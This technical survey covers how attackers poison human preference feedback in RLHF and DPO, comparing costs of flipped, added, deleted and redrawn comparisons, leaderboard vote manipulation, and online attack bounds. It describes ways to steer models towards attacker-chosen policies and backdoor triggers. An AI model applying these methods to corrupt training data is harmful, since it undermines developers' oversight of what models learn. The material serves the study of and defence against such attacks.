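# Attack budgets and cost measures for manipulating human feedback in preference-based reward learning

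## Learning a reward from human comparisons, and who can alter them

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine-learning system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Designers use it where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip or a chatbot giving useful advice. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of language models use to make answers more helpful and less harmful. The judgements replace the formula, so a person who can change some of them can change what the system learns to do. Researchers who study this manipulation count the changes. The attack cost is the amount of manipulation an attacker uses, and an attack budget is an upper limit on that amount.

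### States, trajectories and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system is in some state at each step, takes an action and moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) apply this scheme to language models, with all the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. They then simplify, as most of this literature does, by treating the whole response as one unit, so that a trajectory is a prompt together with its response.

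A reward function gives each trajectory a number, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies that number. In preference-based reward learning, nobody observes it, and the learner learns only from comparisons, each of which is one human judgement of which of two trajectories is better. A query is one request for a comparison. The learner may query the same pair many times and get different answers.

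*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a system can learn from relatively few human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in three to five seconds on average. They could also mark the two as equal or decline to compare them. For a set of simulated robotics tasks, 700 queries were enough for training, and across the experiments people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The drawback is that each judgement shapes a great deal of behaviour that no human ever looks at.

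To get from judgements to numbers, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(τ) for the reward of trajectory τ. The model makes the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a probability of one half. If τ₁'s reward is 0.6 higher than τ₂'s, then e^(−0.6) is about 0.549 and the probability is 1/1.549, or about 0.65. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' Elo scores predicts how often one beats the other.

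Two properties of the model matter for manipulation. First, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probability of any choice, so comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Second, the learner needs people to be somewhat inconsistent. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if people always chose the better trajectory, however small its advantage, the comparisons could leave the best policy undetermined. Perfectly consistent answers rank the trajectories but don't show how much better one is than another, and a ranking alone isn't enough to score a policy that sometimes leads to a good outcome and sometimes to a bad one.

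The learner estimates the size of a reward difference from how often the answers favour one option over the other. If 65 of 100 answers favour τ₁, inverting the model gives a reward difference of about 0.62. If somebody reverses 15 of those 65 answers, the count becomes 50 to 50 and the estimated difference falls to zero, yet no single record looks wrong. The altered answers look as if they came from a different reward function, the manipulated reward, which the learner then optimises.

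### From comparisons to a policy

The older route has two stages. In the first, the developer fits a reward model, usually a language model with a layer added that outputs a single score. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimises the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which is small when the model scores the preferred response well above the other. In the second stage a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy π to maximise the expected score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and a reference policy π₀. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and π₀ is normally the model as it stood before this training began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: the reward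 model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Their own contribution was to drop the first stage. The best policy for the penalised objective has a known form,

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The equation also shows how strongly the choice of β turns reward into behaviour. With β = 0.6, a reward difference of 0.6 multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by e, about 2.7; with β = 0.3 it multiplies them by about 7.4.

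Now solve the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in which the policy is the only unknown:

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

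Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is largest where the policy's implied ranking disagrees most with the label, so a reversed label has the most effect on pairs the policy had ranked correctly.

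In theory the two routes have the same optimal policy. However, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO applies only to one-step problems, where the learner sees a prompt and gives a single response. This includes a chatbot's reply but excludes most of robotics.

### Fixed datasets and live questions

In offline learning, somebody collects the comparisons first and the learner trains on the finished dataset. DPO normally works this way, often with a dataset that other people published. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, explain that developers reuse published datasets because hiring annotators is expensive. One of the two datasets they study, Stanford Human Preferences, has about 349,000 training pairs on 39,000 prompts. Its compilers derived the preferences from up-votes and down-votes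 on Reddit, so the people who voted are in effect its annotators.

In online learning, the system collects comparisons during training. In their 2017 work on robotics and Atari tasks, Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: the policy produced new trajectories, people compared clips from them, and the reward model was updated on the answers. They found that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

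Wang and colleagues designed an online method that uses less human time, and the main theoretical work on attacking online learners takes this method as its target. The method places an interface between a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and the human. The system first acts at random to produce one trajectory, which it keeps as the reference trajectory (unrelated to the reference policy above). The interface then maintains the set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the functions still in the set give it roughly the same reward. If they do, the interface returns a value without querying the human. If they don't, it sends the new trajectory and the reference trajectory to the human a fixed number of times, averages the answers, converts the average into a reward difference by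 inverting σ, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit. The number of queries depends on how complicated the possible reward functions are and does not grow with the amount of experience the algorithm needs.

An attacker with a fixed dataset can, at best, study every comparison before changing any. An online attacker has to choose each answer without knowing which trajectories will come next, though its answers help determine which ones do. Errors also persist in Wang and colleagues' interface, which stores each estimate and returns the stored value whenever the same trajectory comes up again.

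### Who can alter the comparisons

The annotator is the obvious person who could alter a comparison. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) call a malicious annotator who changes only the label "arguably the most realistic scenario". Their annotator can flip a label, reversing the recorded outcome of an existing comparison, but cannot change the prompt or either response. They also assume the annotator can see the whole labelled dataset, which is more access than a contractor labelling one batch would ordinarily have. *RLHFPoison* (2023), which also attacks human preference datasets, makes the same assumption and presents it as a worst case.

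Real annotators can be weaker or stronger than this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that training at scale needs many evaluators, so some may be compromised. It also notes that some projects let evaluators hold open-ended conversations with the model. These evaluators write the prompts too, and can insert whole examples. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) studies tampering with the annotation process to plant a secret trigger that later unlocks harmful answers to any prompt.

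An attacker might also intercept honest answers before they reach the learner. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, using the interface of Wang and colleagues, and suggest commercial competitors and people with a grudge as likely attackers. The attacker can read and replace each answer but cannot choose which trajectories the learner asks about. It must know which trajectories its target behaviour could produce. It must also know the true reward of the reference trajectory, which the learner never observes and someone intercepting answers in practice would rarely know.

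A data supplier acts earlier in the process and at a distance from the developers. Baumgärtner and colleagues imagine a marketing team that wants a model to mention its product favourably and adds suitable pairs to a public preference dataset. The team writes both the responses and the labels, but has no say in how developers train on them. Nika and colleagues assume a much more powerful supplier, who has full knowledge of the environment and, for any direction in the numerical space in which the learner represents trajectories, can find a pair that differs only in that direction. This is a strong assumption for real text, because somebody would have to write a sensible response whose representation falls at the right point in that space.

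Entezami and Naseh study attacks by the platform that does the training. Many developers rely on ready-made RLHF software, and one library, TRL, has more than eight million downloads by their count. A malicious platform receives the user's entire dataset, finds the records on a targeted topic and flips their labels before training. The number of altered comparisons probably understates the danger here, because an operator who runs the training code could tamper with the reward model or the finished policy directly, and would have little reason to limit the number of flips.

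Ordinary users are the least privileged attackers because they see only the model's outputs and influence only their own conversations. Companies collect feedback from people using their products, and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that manipulating this feedback could bias a reward model towards particular political groups or unscientific views. The paper's own experiment uses numerical ratings of responses rather than comparisons.

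These differences in knowledge affect the cost of an attack. An attacker who sees everything can pick the most effective alterations, while one with the same powers but less information has to guess. The minimum cost for the fully informed attacker is therefore a lower bound on the cost for the less informed one.

### Strategic alteration and ordinary error

Human labels contain mistakes even when nobody manipulates them. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random. This lowers a preference probability of 0.65 only slightly, to about 0.63, so people still choose the better trajectory more often than the worse one, and collecting more answers still reveals which is better.

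An attacker who chooses which answers to change can do far more than the same number of random changes would. Suppose ten pairs of trajectories are each queried 100 times, and the better trajectory in each pair gets 65 of the answers. Reversing 100 of the 1,000 answers at random leaves each pair at about 62 to 38 on average, and the majority still favors the better trajectory in all ten. Reversing 30 well-chosen answers on a single pair changes its split to 35 to 65, so the learner estimates that the worse trajectory is better by the same margin by which it was actually worse. A quality check that looks for a raised error rate over the whole dataset would find 10% of answers changed in the first case and 3% in the second.

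This is why Yang and colleagues, in their work on online attacks, set aside earlier methods for handling noisy preferences, which address errors that nobody designed to mislead the learner. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) make the same distinction for offline training in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead use one model for both errors and attacks, in which some fraction of the pairs is corrupt, whatever the cause. This is safer for a defender, because a guarantee against every possible corruption of a given size also covers accidental errors of that size. But the guarantee is pessimistic, since real mistakes rarely occur where they would do the most harm.

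When the alterations are deliberate, the error rate is not very informative without knowing what the attacker wanted. Several of these papers therefore fix a target policy, the behaviour the attacker wants the learner to adopt, and measure cost as the number of human judgements the attacker must alter to reach it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) minimises the number of flipped labels, while Nika and colleagues minimise the number of added comparisons. In online learning, the count can cover a single trajectory or the whole of training.

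## The unit of cost: flipped, added, deleted and redrawn comparisons

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 comparisons of trajectory A with trajectory B, and 700 of them favour A. An attacker wants the learner to conclude that people prefer A only 40% of the time. If the dataset covers only this pair, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to it predicts the same share as the data, so the attacker must lower the share favouring A from 70% to 40%. The number of comparisons this takes depends on how the attacker can alter the dataset.

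Let n be the number of comparisons, p the share that favours A, and q the lower share that the attacker wants. At the start, np answers favour A.

Each label flip turns an answer for A into one for B, so after k flips, np − k of the n answers favour A. Setting (np − k)/n equal to q gives k = n(p − q), which is 300 here.

The attacker deletes comparisons whose answers favour A. This also shrinks the dataset, so the condition becomes (np − k)/(n − k) = q, which gives k = n(p − q)/(1 − q), or 500 deletions.

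An addition inserts a new comparison, here another answer in favour of B. Solving np/(n + k) = q gives k = n(p − q)/q, or 750 additions.

| Unit | Number needed | In the example | Dataset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | n(p − q) | 300 | 400 of 1,000 favour A |
| Deletion | n(p − q)/(1 − q) | 500 | 200 of 500 favour A |
| Addition | n(p − q)/q | 750 | 700 of 1,750 favour A |

All three datasets give the same fitted reward difference, about −0.41, as long as nothing else affects the fit. In a training set with other data, 1,750 answers carry more weight than 500. Flipping always takes the fewest changes, because the number of deletions is the number of flips divided by 1 − q, and the number of additions is the number of flips divided by q. When q is one half, deletion and addition each take twice as many changes as flipping. Below one half, the attacker needs fewer deletions than additions,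 and the gap widens quickly. Bringing the share down to 0.1 takes 600 flips, 667 deletions or 6,000 additions. Additions alone can't bring the share to zero, because the 700 original answers remain.

Flipping takes the fewest operations only if each flip counts as one. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) treats a flip as deleting the original comparison and adding its reverse, so the 300 flips become 600 operations, more than the 500 deletions. Notation can also double the count. Kusaka and colleagues write the two possible labels as +1 and −1 and add up the absolute changes, so each flip adds 2 to their total.

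The unit also reflects who the attacker is. Anyone who filters a dataset can delete comparisons, and an annotator who declines to answer has much the same effect, because the comparison never enters the data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) defines deletion as setting a comparison's weight in the fit to zero, and caps the share dropped, for example at 1%. Nika and colleagues count additions, but their attacker can invent any pair of trajectories, so one addition may move the learner much further than one more answer about A and B.

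Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured flips, deletions and additions on real comparisons. Most of their data come from public leaderboards of language models, where visitors compare two models' answers and the site fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model. In each of seven datasets, two of them sports results, they searched for a small set of changes that would put a different competitor in first place, stopping at 5% of the dataset.

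| Dataset | Comparisons | Flips | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 55k set | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM Judges set | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | more than 5% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | more than 5% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | more than 5% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

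The additions column here assumes an attacker who chooses both the pair and the result. To overtake a single rival, the attacker must push the share past one half, which by the formulas above takes twice as many deletions or additions as flips. In six of the datasets, the attack did take 1.5 to 2 times as many deletions as flips, but in WebDev Arena it took 15 times as many. Additions were less effective than the formula predicts in every dataset. In Vision Arena, nearly 1,500 additions failed to achieve what 25 flips did. The formulas are only a rough guide because they treat one pair in isolation, while votes on a leaderboard link many models. The counts are also upper limits on the true minimum, since the search picks changes one after another and can miss a smaller set.

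### Counts and shares

Authors often report a manipulated share, which is the number of altered comparisons divided by the total in the dataset. Flipping 300 of 1,000 comparisons gives a share of 30%. The 750 additions make up 43% of the enlarged dataset but equal 75% of the original's size. Deletions don't fit the definition, since the 500 comparisons that remain are genuine, so the sensible figure is the fraction of the original data that was deleted, which is half.

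A share of corrupted pairs can also cover more than one kind of alteration. Mandal and colleagues count a pair as corrupt if somebody flipped its label or changed the features of its trajectories, so two changes of very different difficulty count equally toward the share.

For a single pair, the share is more stable than the count. All three formulas are proportional to n, so with 10,000 honest answers instead of 1,000, the attacker needs 3,000 flips instead of 300, which is still 30%. But most of a large dataset is unrelated to any particular target, so more honest data on other subjects may not make the attack harder.

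Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this with false financial news. They trained Zephyr, a small open language model, on upvotes and downvotes, and mixed ratings that rewarded false headlines into ordinary feedback. The original model chose the false statement in 34% of multiple-choice questions. After training with 100 manipulated ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, slightly under 1% of the total, it did so in 73%. Across their runs, the attack's success was much more closely related to the number of manipulated ratings than to their share. They suggest that the manipulated examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly unrelated to that direction and so doesn't cancel the effect.

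The evidence covers only a forced choice between two answers. When the same researchers asked open questions about news or invented animals, the model went back to its earlier answers, even when 40% of the ratings in a dataset of 5,000 were manipulated. In a preliminary run with 5,000 manipulated ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false content in only 16% of its answers. It is therefore premature to conclude that a hundred bad ratings are enough at any scale. The forced-choice result does show that a share of manipulated ratings under 1% does not ensure safety, and that the share is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset's size and roughly how much of it bears on the target.

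### Whole flips and shifts in probability

Kusaka and colleagues also define an idealised cost that measures changes in label probabilities instead of counting flipped labels. The attacker changes η, the probability that a pair's label favours its first response, to a new value η_A, and the cost is the sum of |η − η_A| over all pairs. Moving one pair from 0.7 to 0.4 costs 0.3, however many times annotators judge that pair. This makes the attack easier to optimise, because choosing probabilities is a convex problem that standard software can solve, while choosing whole labels to flip requires searching a vast number of combinations.

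Repeated annotation connects the two measures. If m annotators judge each pair, the share that favours the first response can be any multiple of 1/m from 0 to 1, and a shift of 0.3 takes 0.3m flips. That is three flips when m is 10 and 300 when m is 1,000, as in the example. With four annotators, the only possible shares are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the attacker has to use the one nearest the intended share. With one annotator, the attacker can only reverse the label or leave it unchanged, and any shift of less than one half rounds to no change.

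In tests on synthetic data, Kusaka and colleagues computed the lowest-cost probabilities for a chosen target and then rounded them to multiples of 1/m. The rounding made the fitted reward model miss its target somewhat, and a larger m reduced the error. With a large dataset, the error could be as small as about a tenth of the intended change, even with a single annotator per pair, presumably because the rounding errors on many pairs partly offset one another. The idealised cost is therefore a usable approximation for large datasets, but a poor one when there are few comparisons and each has a single label.

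### Flipping and redrawing

In Yang and colleagues' online attack, whenever the learner queries a trajectory that the target policy would not produce, the attacker replaces the human's answer with one drawn at random, rather than deliberately reversing it. The probabilities for the draw follow from the manipulated reward. The new answer often matches the old one, and Yang and colleagues count only answers that differ towards the attack cost, so the number of redrawn answers is larger than the cost.

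Let p now be the probability that the human prefers the queried trajectory to the reference trajectory, and q the probability under the manipulated reward. A redrawn answer differs from the original in two cases. Either the human favoured the trajectory and the new answer doesn't, with probability p(1 − q), or the reverse happens, with probability q(1 − p). On average, then, redrawing alters a share

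p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

of the answers. The two kinds of change work against each other, and only their difference, p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q, moves the learner's estimate. An attacker who made changes in one direction only would alter a share |p − q|. No method can do with less on average, since each altered answer moves the total by one.

In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid, where a step right has a mean reward of 0.8 and a step down has 0.2. Stepping down is both the reference and the behaviour the attacker wants. People therefore prefer right to down with probability σ(0.8 − 0.2), about 0.646. The attack sets the reward for stepping right to zero, which lowers this probability to σ(0 − 0.2), about 0.450. Redrawing the answers at the new probability changes about 51% of them, although changing about 20% would be enough.

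The gap is even wider for a step to the left, which has a mean reward of 0.3. There p is about 0.525 and a shift of 0.075 would be enough, but redrawing again alters half of the answers. If p and q were equal, redrawing would still alter a share 2p(1 − p) of the answers, with no effect. The cost of a redrawing attack is therefore a poor measure of how far the attacker had to move the learner's estimate, and a comparison with a flipping attack should use |p − q|.

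Redrawing has one practical advantage in that the attacker needn't read the human's answer. An attacker who changes answers in only one direction must read each one before deciding whether to reverse it. If that attacker chooses at random among the answers it could reverse, the learner can't tell the two methods apart, because each answer favours the trajectory with probability q in both cases.

Yang and colleagues test their defence against a different simulated attacker, who flips a fixed number of answers about each trajectory that doesn't step down, always against that trajectory. None of these flips cancel out, so the same attack cost produces a larger shift than in the redrawing attack, although both attacks use the same definition of cost.

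### What a count leaves out

Every unit so far gives each comparison the same weight. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, the effect of a flip on DPO's training signal is proportional to the difference between the numerical representations of the two responses, so reversing a choice between two near-identical answers does almost nothing. Votes in the leaderboard data also differ in their effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues flipped 30 of the 57,477 votes in the 55k set. When they picked the votes by estimated influence, the rank correlation with the original order fell from 1 to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places. Flipping 30 votes at random had almost no effect.

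A low count may also depend on powers that few attackers have. In another test, Oyarhoseini and colleagues revealed the pairs one at a time, and the attacker could set or refuse each result but not choose the next pair. Moving a model into or out of the top group then took about 74 actions on average. When the attacker could choose the pairs freely, between one and ten additions were usually enough to change which models were in such a group. The two tests use different group sizes, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

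Hillel and colleagues give a cleaner measure of how much access matters, because they kept the number of manipulated ratings fixed. With 200 of 2,000 ratings manipulated, an attacker who could write training examples directly got the model to choose a false statement about an invented animal in 97% of multiple-choice questions. An ordinary user, who can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers, got it to do so in 65%. Before either attack, the model chose the false statement in 5% of questions.

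Some manipulation involves no false judgements. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied about 100,000 votes from the leaderboard LMArena and found that someone could raise a model's rank by asking questions only in a language the model handles well, then voting for whichever answer is better. This person flips no votes and adds only honest ones, manipulating the ranking through the choice of questions. The same could happen in a preference dataset to which users contribute their own prompts.

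Voters on such sites don't know which models they are comparing, so an attacker who wants to favour one has to identify it. Fleisig and colleagues identified models with published weights with more than 80% precision by calculating the probability each candidate model assigned to the text. For models available only through a company's interface, they had to rely on similarity between texts, and precision was 40 to 50%. That is better than chance, but many votes would still be based on a wrong guess, so a count that assumes perfect identification understates the number of votes the attacker needs.

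Computation can reduce the number of comparisons an attacker must manipulate, but it is a cost too. The more computationally intensive method that Fleisig and colleagues tried recalculates all scores for each vote to find which answer helps the favoured model most. With at most 10,000 extra votes, it raised models by up to 20 places. A simple voting rule that needs no recalculation raised them by up to 15 places and got more models into the top five, 15 against eight, so the extra computation helped rather little here. It could matter more in other settings. Yang and colleagues' work on fixed datasets finds that even deciding whether any set of flips reaches a chosen target policy is a problem with no known efficient general solution. Their online attacker must also examine every query, including those it leaves alone, to see whether the trajectory fits the target policy, and the attack cost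 does not include this work.

Researchers outside preference training have begun to put prices on manipulated votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a cost model for N actions, where an action is a vote or another interaction with the site, and the site allows at most L of them per account:

total cost = cost of identifying the models + ⌈N/L⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action.

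The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Without a limit, one account is enough. With a limit of ten, the 750 additions in the opening example would take 75 accounts. The number of accounts needed therefore depends on the site's rules as well as on the number of votes, and the site can raise it without changing how it fits its scores.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026) makes a similar calculation in dollars for Community Notes, in which users of X rate each other's fact-checks. A vote takes ten seconds, or about five cents of labour at California's minimum wage. An account costs about $3 a month, nearly all of it for the required verified phone number, and must be at least six months old before it can rate notes. The paper estimates that manipulating a note typically takes 5 to 15 votes. At one account per vote, 15 votes cost 75 cents in labour and $45 a month for accounts, although the attacker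 can use the same accounts on many notes. The six-month wait may deter attackers more than the cost does.

These amounts don't carry over directly to training data. An annotator paid by a developer already has an account and earns a wage for every answer, true or false, so altering a comparison has a negative monetary cost. The main limits on the annotator are the number of comparisons they are assigned and the risk of dismissal.

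Neither cost model has a term for detection, though the accounts in the leaderboard model serve partly to avoid it. The number of alterations affects the risk. If each altered record had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being noticed, the probability that all would escape notice would be 74% for 300 flips and 47% for 750 additions. But the chance per record surely differs between units. An auditor who asks annotators to judge a sample again may find a flip, and a sudden rise in the number of answers about one pair may reveal additions. After 500 deletions, the same audit would find nothing wrong with the remaining data, and the auditor would need a record of the original data to notice that any was missing.

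## Cost per trajectory and cost over all of training

An online learner collects answers about one trajectory at a time, so the alterations can be counted for each trajectory or for the whole of training. Yang and colleagues, whose online attack redraws answers at random, define both counts. Their learner queries each trajectory τ against the reference trajectory τ₀ a fixed number of times, m. Write oᵢ(τ, τ₀) for the human's i-th answer and õᵢ(τ, τ₀) for the answer that reaches the learner. The local attack cost of τ is

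L(τ) = Σᵢ 1{õᵢ(τ, τ₀) ≠ oᵢ(τ, τ₀)}, with i running from 1 to m,

where 1{…} is one if the two answers differ and zero if they match. The global attack cost adds these up over all the trajectories τ₁, τ₂, … that the learner queries:

G = Σₖ L(τₖ).

Two attacks with the same global cost can have very different local costs. Suppose the learner queries ten trajectories 100 times each, and 70 of the 100 answers about each trajectory favour it over the reference. One attacker reverses four of those 70 answers for each trajectory, or 40 in total. Another reverses 40 answers about a single trajectory and none about the other nine.

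| | Four reversals on each of ten | 40 reversals on one |
|---|---|---|
| Global attack cost | 40 | 40 |
| Highest local attack cost | 4 | 40 |
| Answers favouring an attacked trajectory | 66 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Its estimated reward minus the reference's (0.85 before) | 0.66 | −0.85 |

After the first attack, all ten trajectories still look better than the reference. After the second, one of them looks worse than the reference by as much as it was actually better. A limit of ten alterations per trajectory would rule out the second attack, though it would allow up to 100 alterations in total. A limit of 40 alterations in total would allow both attacks.

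The appropriate limit depends on the attacker. An annotator who answers only a few of the queries about each trajectory faces something like a local limit, while an intruder who can tamper with answers for one afternoon faces a global one. Yang and colleagues consider the local cost a more accurate measure of effort. It better indicates how far the learner's estimate for one trajectory can move, because altering L answers shifts the share of answers favouring that trajectory by at most L/m. But it doesn't measure the attacker's total work, which also depends on how many trajectories the learner asks about.

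### When the learner asks a human

The interface that Wang and colleagues designed, which they call Preference-to-Reward, keeps that number small. For each trajectory τ whose reward the reinforcement-learning algorithm requests, it takes these steps:

1. If it has already stored a reward for τ, it returns that value.
2. If τ is new and the reward functions still in its set disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀) by less than 2ε₀, where ε₀ is a tolerance chosen in advance, it stores and returns the difference that any one of them gives.
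3. If the disagreement is larger, it queries the human m times, then stores and returns the reward difference estimated from the answers.
4. After each such round of queries, it removes every reward function whose squared errors, added up over all the trajectories queried so far, exceed ε₀²/4.

The number of times the interface reaches the third step depends on how much the reward of one trajectory reveals about the rewards of others. Wang and colleagues measure this with the Eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which no reward can be reliably predicted from the earlier ones. This means that for each trajectory in the sequence, there are two candidate reward functions that nearly agree on all the earlier trajectories but clearly disagree on this one. A single threshold ε′, which must be at least ε₀, defines "nearly" and "clearly": the square root of the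 summed squared differences between the two functions on the earlier trajectories is at most ε′, and their difference on the new one is at least ε′.

Suppose every candidate function scores a response by its length, at some unknown number of points per word. One accurate comparison between responses of different lengths then determines the reward differences between all other responses, so the dimension is very small. If the reward is a weighted sum of n features, the dimension is n, up to a logarithmic factor. At the other extreme, suppose the candidates include every possible table of rewards, with a separate entry for each combination of state and action. Learning one entry gives no information about the rest, so the dimension is about the number of entries.

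Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the interface queries at most d trajectories, where d is the Eluder dimension of the candidate functions. The interface queries a trajectory only when functions that fit all the earlier answers disagree about it, and d is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories that can meet this condition.

For the proof to work, the true reward function must never fall out of the set. Each estimate therefore has to be within ε₀/(4√d) of the truth, so that the squared errors on d trajectories add up to at most ε₀²/16, safely below the limit in the fourth step. That accuracy requires

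m = c · d · ln(d/δ) / (ε₀²α²)

queries per trajectory. Here c is a constant, δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts, and α is the smallest slope of σ over the range of possible reward differences.

### The manipulated reward

The attacker wants the learner to adopt a deterministic target policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. True rewards r* lie between zero and H, the number of steps in a trajectory. Yang and colleagues define the manipulated reward as

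r†(τ) = r*(τ) if the target policy can produce τ, and r†(τ) = 0 otherwise.

The redrawn answers about a trajectory that the target policy can't produce therefore favour it with probability σ(−r*(τ₀)), as if its reward were zero.

The target policy is optimal under r†. Other policies earn nothing from trajectories that the target policy can't produce. They earn no more than it does from trajectories it can produce, because it always takes the target action and so makes each of these trajectories at least as likely as any other policy does. The reinforcement-learning algorithm receives r† in place of r* and finds a policy whose expected reward under r† is within a chosen margin ε of the best. Yang and colleagues also claim that this policy must behave much like the target policy.

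The attack depends on two conditions. One is that the reference trajectory τ₀ must have a true reward of zero if the target policy can't produce it. Yang and colleagues derive this from consistency, since a trajectory compared with itself should win half the time. The condition also matters in practice, because r(τ₀) − r(τ₀) is zero under every reward function, so the interface never asks a human about τ₀ and the attacker has no chance to lower its reward. Suppose the reference has a true reward of 0.8 and the target behaviour earns 0.2. The answers about the target behaviour arrive unaltered, so the learner places it 0.6 below the reference and repeats the reference instead.

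This condition is hard to meet because zero is the lowest possible reward, and because the learner produces the reference by acting at random, which the attacker can't control.

The other condition is that r† must be among the learner's candidate functions. A complete table of rewards always satisfies this, but a more restricted set often doesn't. If every candidate gives a fixed number of points per word, none can reward responses of one length and give zero to the rest. The altered answers would then contradict every function in the set, and the proofs would no longer apply. So a set that makes learning quick, because each answer provides a lot of information about other trajectories, may also exclude the attacker's preferred reward. Yang and colleagues assume that r† is in the set, and their experiment uses a table.

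### Two bounds on the global cost

Nobody can alter more answers than the learner receives, so any limit on the number of queries is also a limit on the global attack cost. Let N be the number of trajectories the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs for training. Yang and colleagues first prove

G ≤ m · N,

which would be close to the truth only if the learner queried a human about every trajectory. The interface queries at most d of them, which gives the tighter bound

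G ≤ m · d.

The tighter bound doesn't contain N, which is why the attack count levels off. Early in training, most trajectories are new, and the learner queries many of them. It stores each manipulated estimate and reuses it without querying again, so the attacker only has to manipulate the estimate for each trajectory once. The queries stop when the remaining reward functions agree on everything the learner encounters, and the attacker then has no more answers to alter, however long training continues.

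Substituting m into the tighter bound shows what the cost depends on:

m · d = c · d² · ln(d/δ) / (ε₀²α²).

The dimension d appears squared because a larger d requires both querying more trajectories and estimating each one more accurately. Halving the tolerance ε₀ quadruples the bound because doubling the precision of a statistical estimate usually takes four times the data.

The slope α has the same effect, and it can be very small because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. A reward difference of 4 gives a preference probability of 0.982 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993, so the extra unit of reward changes only about one answer in 90. The smallest slope is about 0.197 if people compare single steps with rewards between zero and one, but about 0.0066 if they compare whole trajectories of five such steps, where differences can reach 5. This change in α alone multiplies the bound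 by roughly 870.

These are upper bounds, and they reflect the learner more than the attacker. A learner that asks more questions has a higher bound because there are more answers to alter, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends heavily on the learner's design. The bounds don't show how few alterations would be enough.

### A missing factor in the corollary

Yang and colleagues published their paper in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing*. The corollary in their draft gives the tighter bound as d²/(ε²α²), omitting constants and logarithms. Here ε is the margin by which the final policy may fall short of the best one, and it can differ greatly from the tolerance ε₀.

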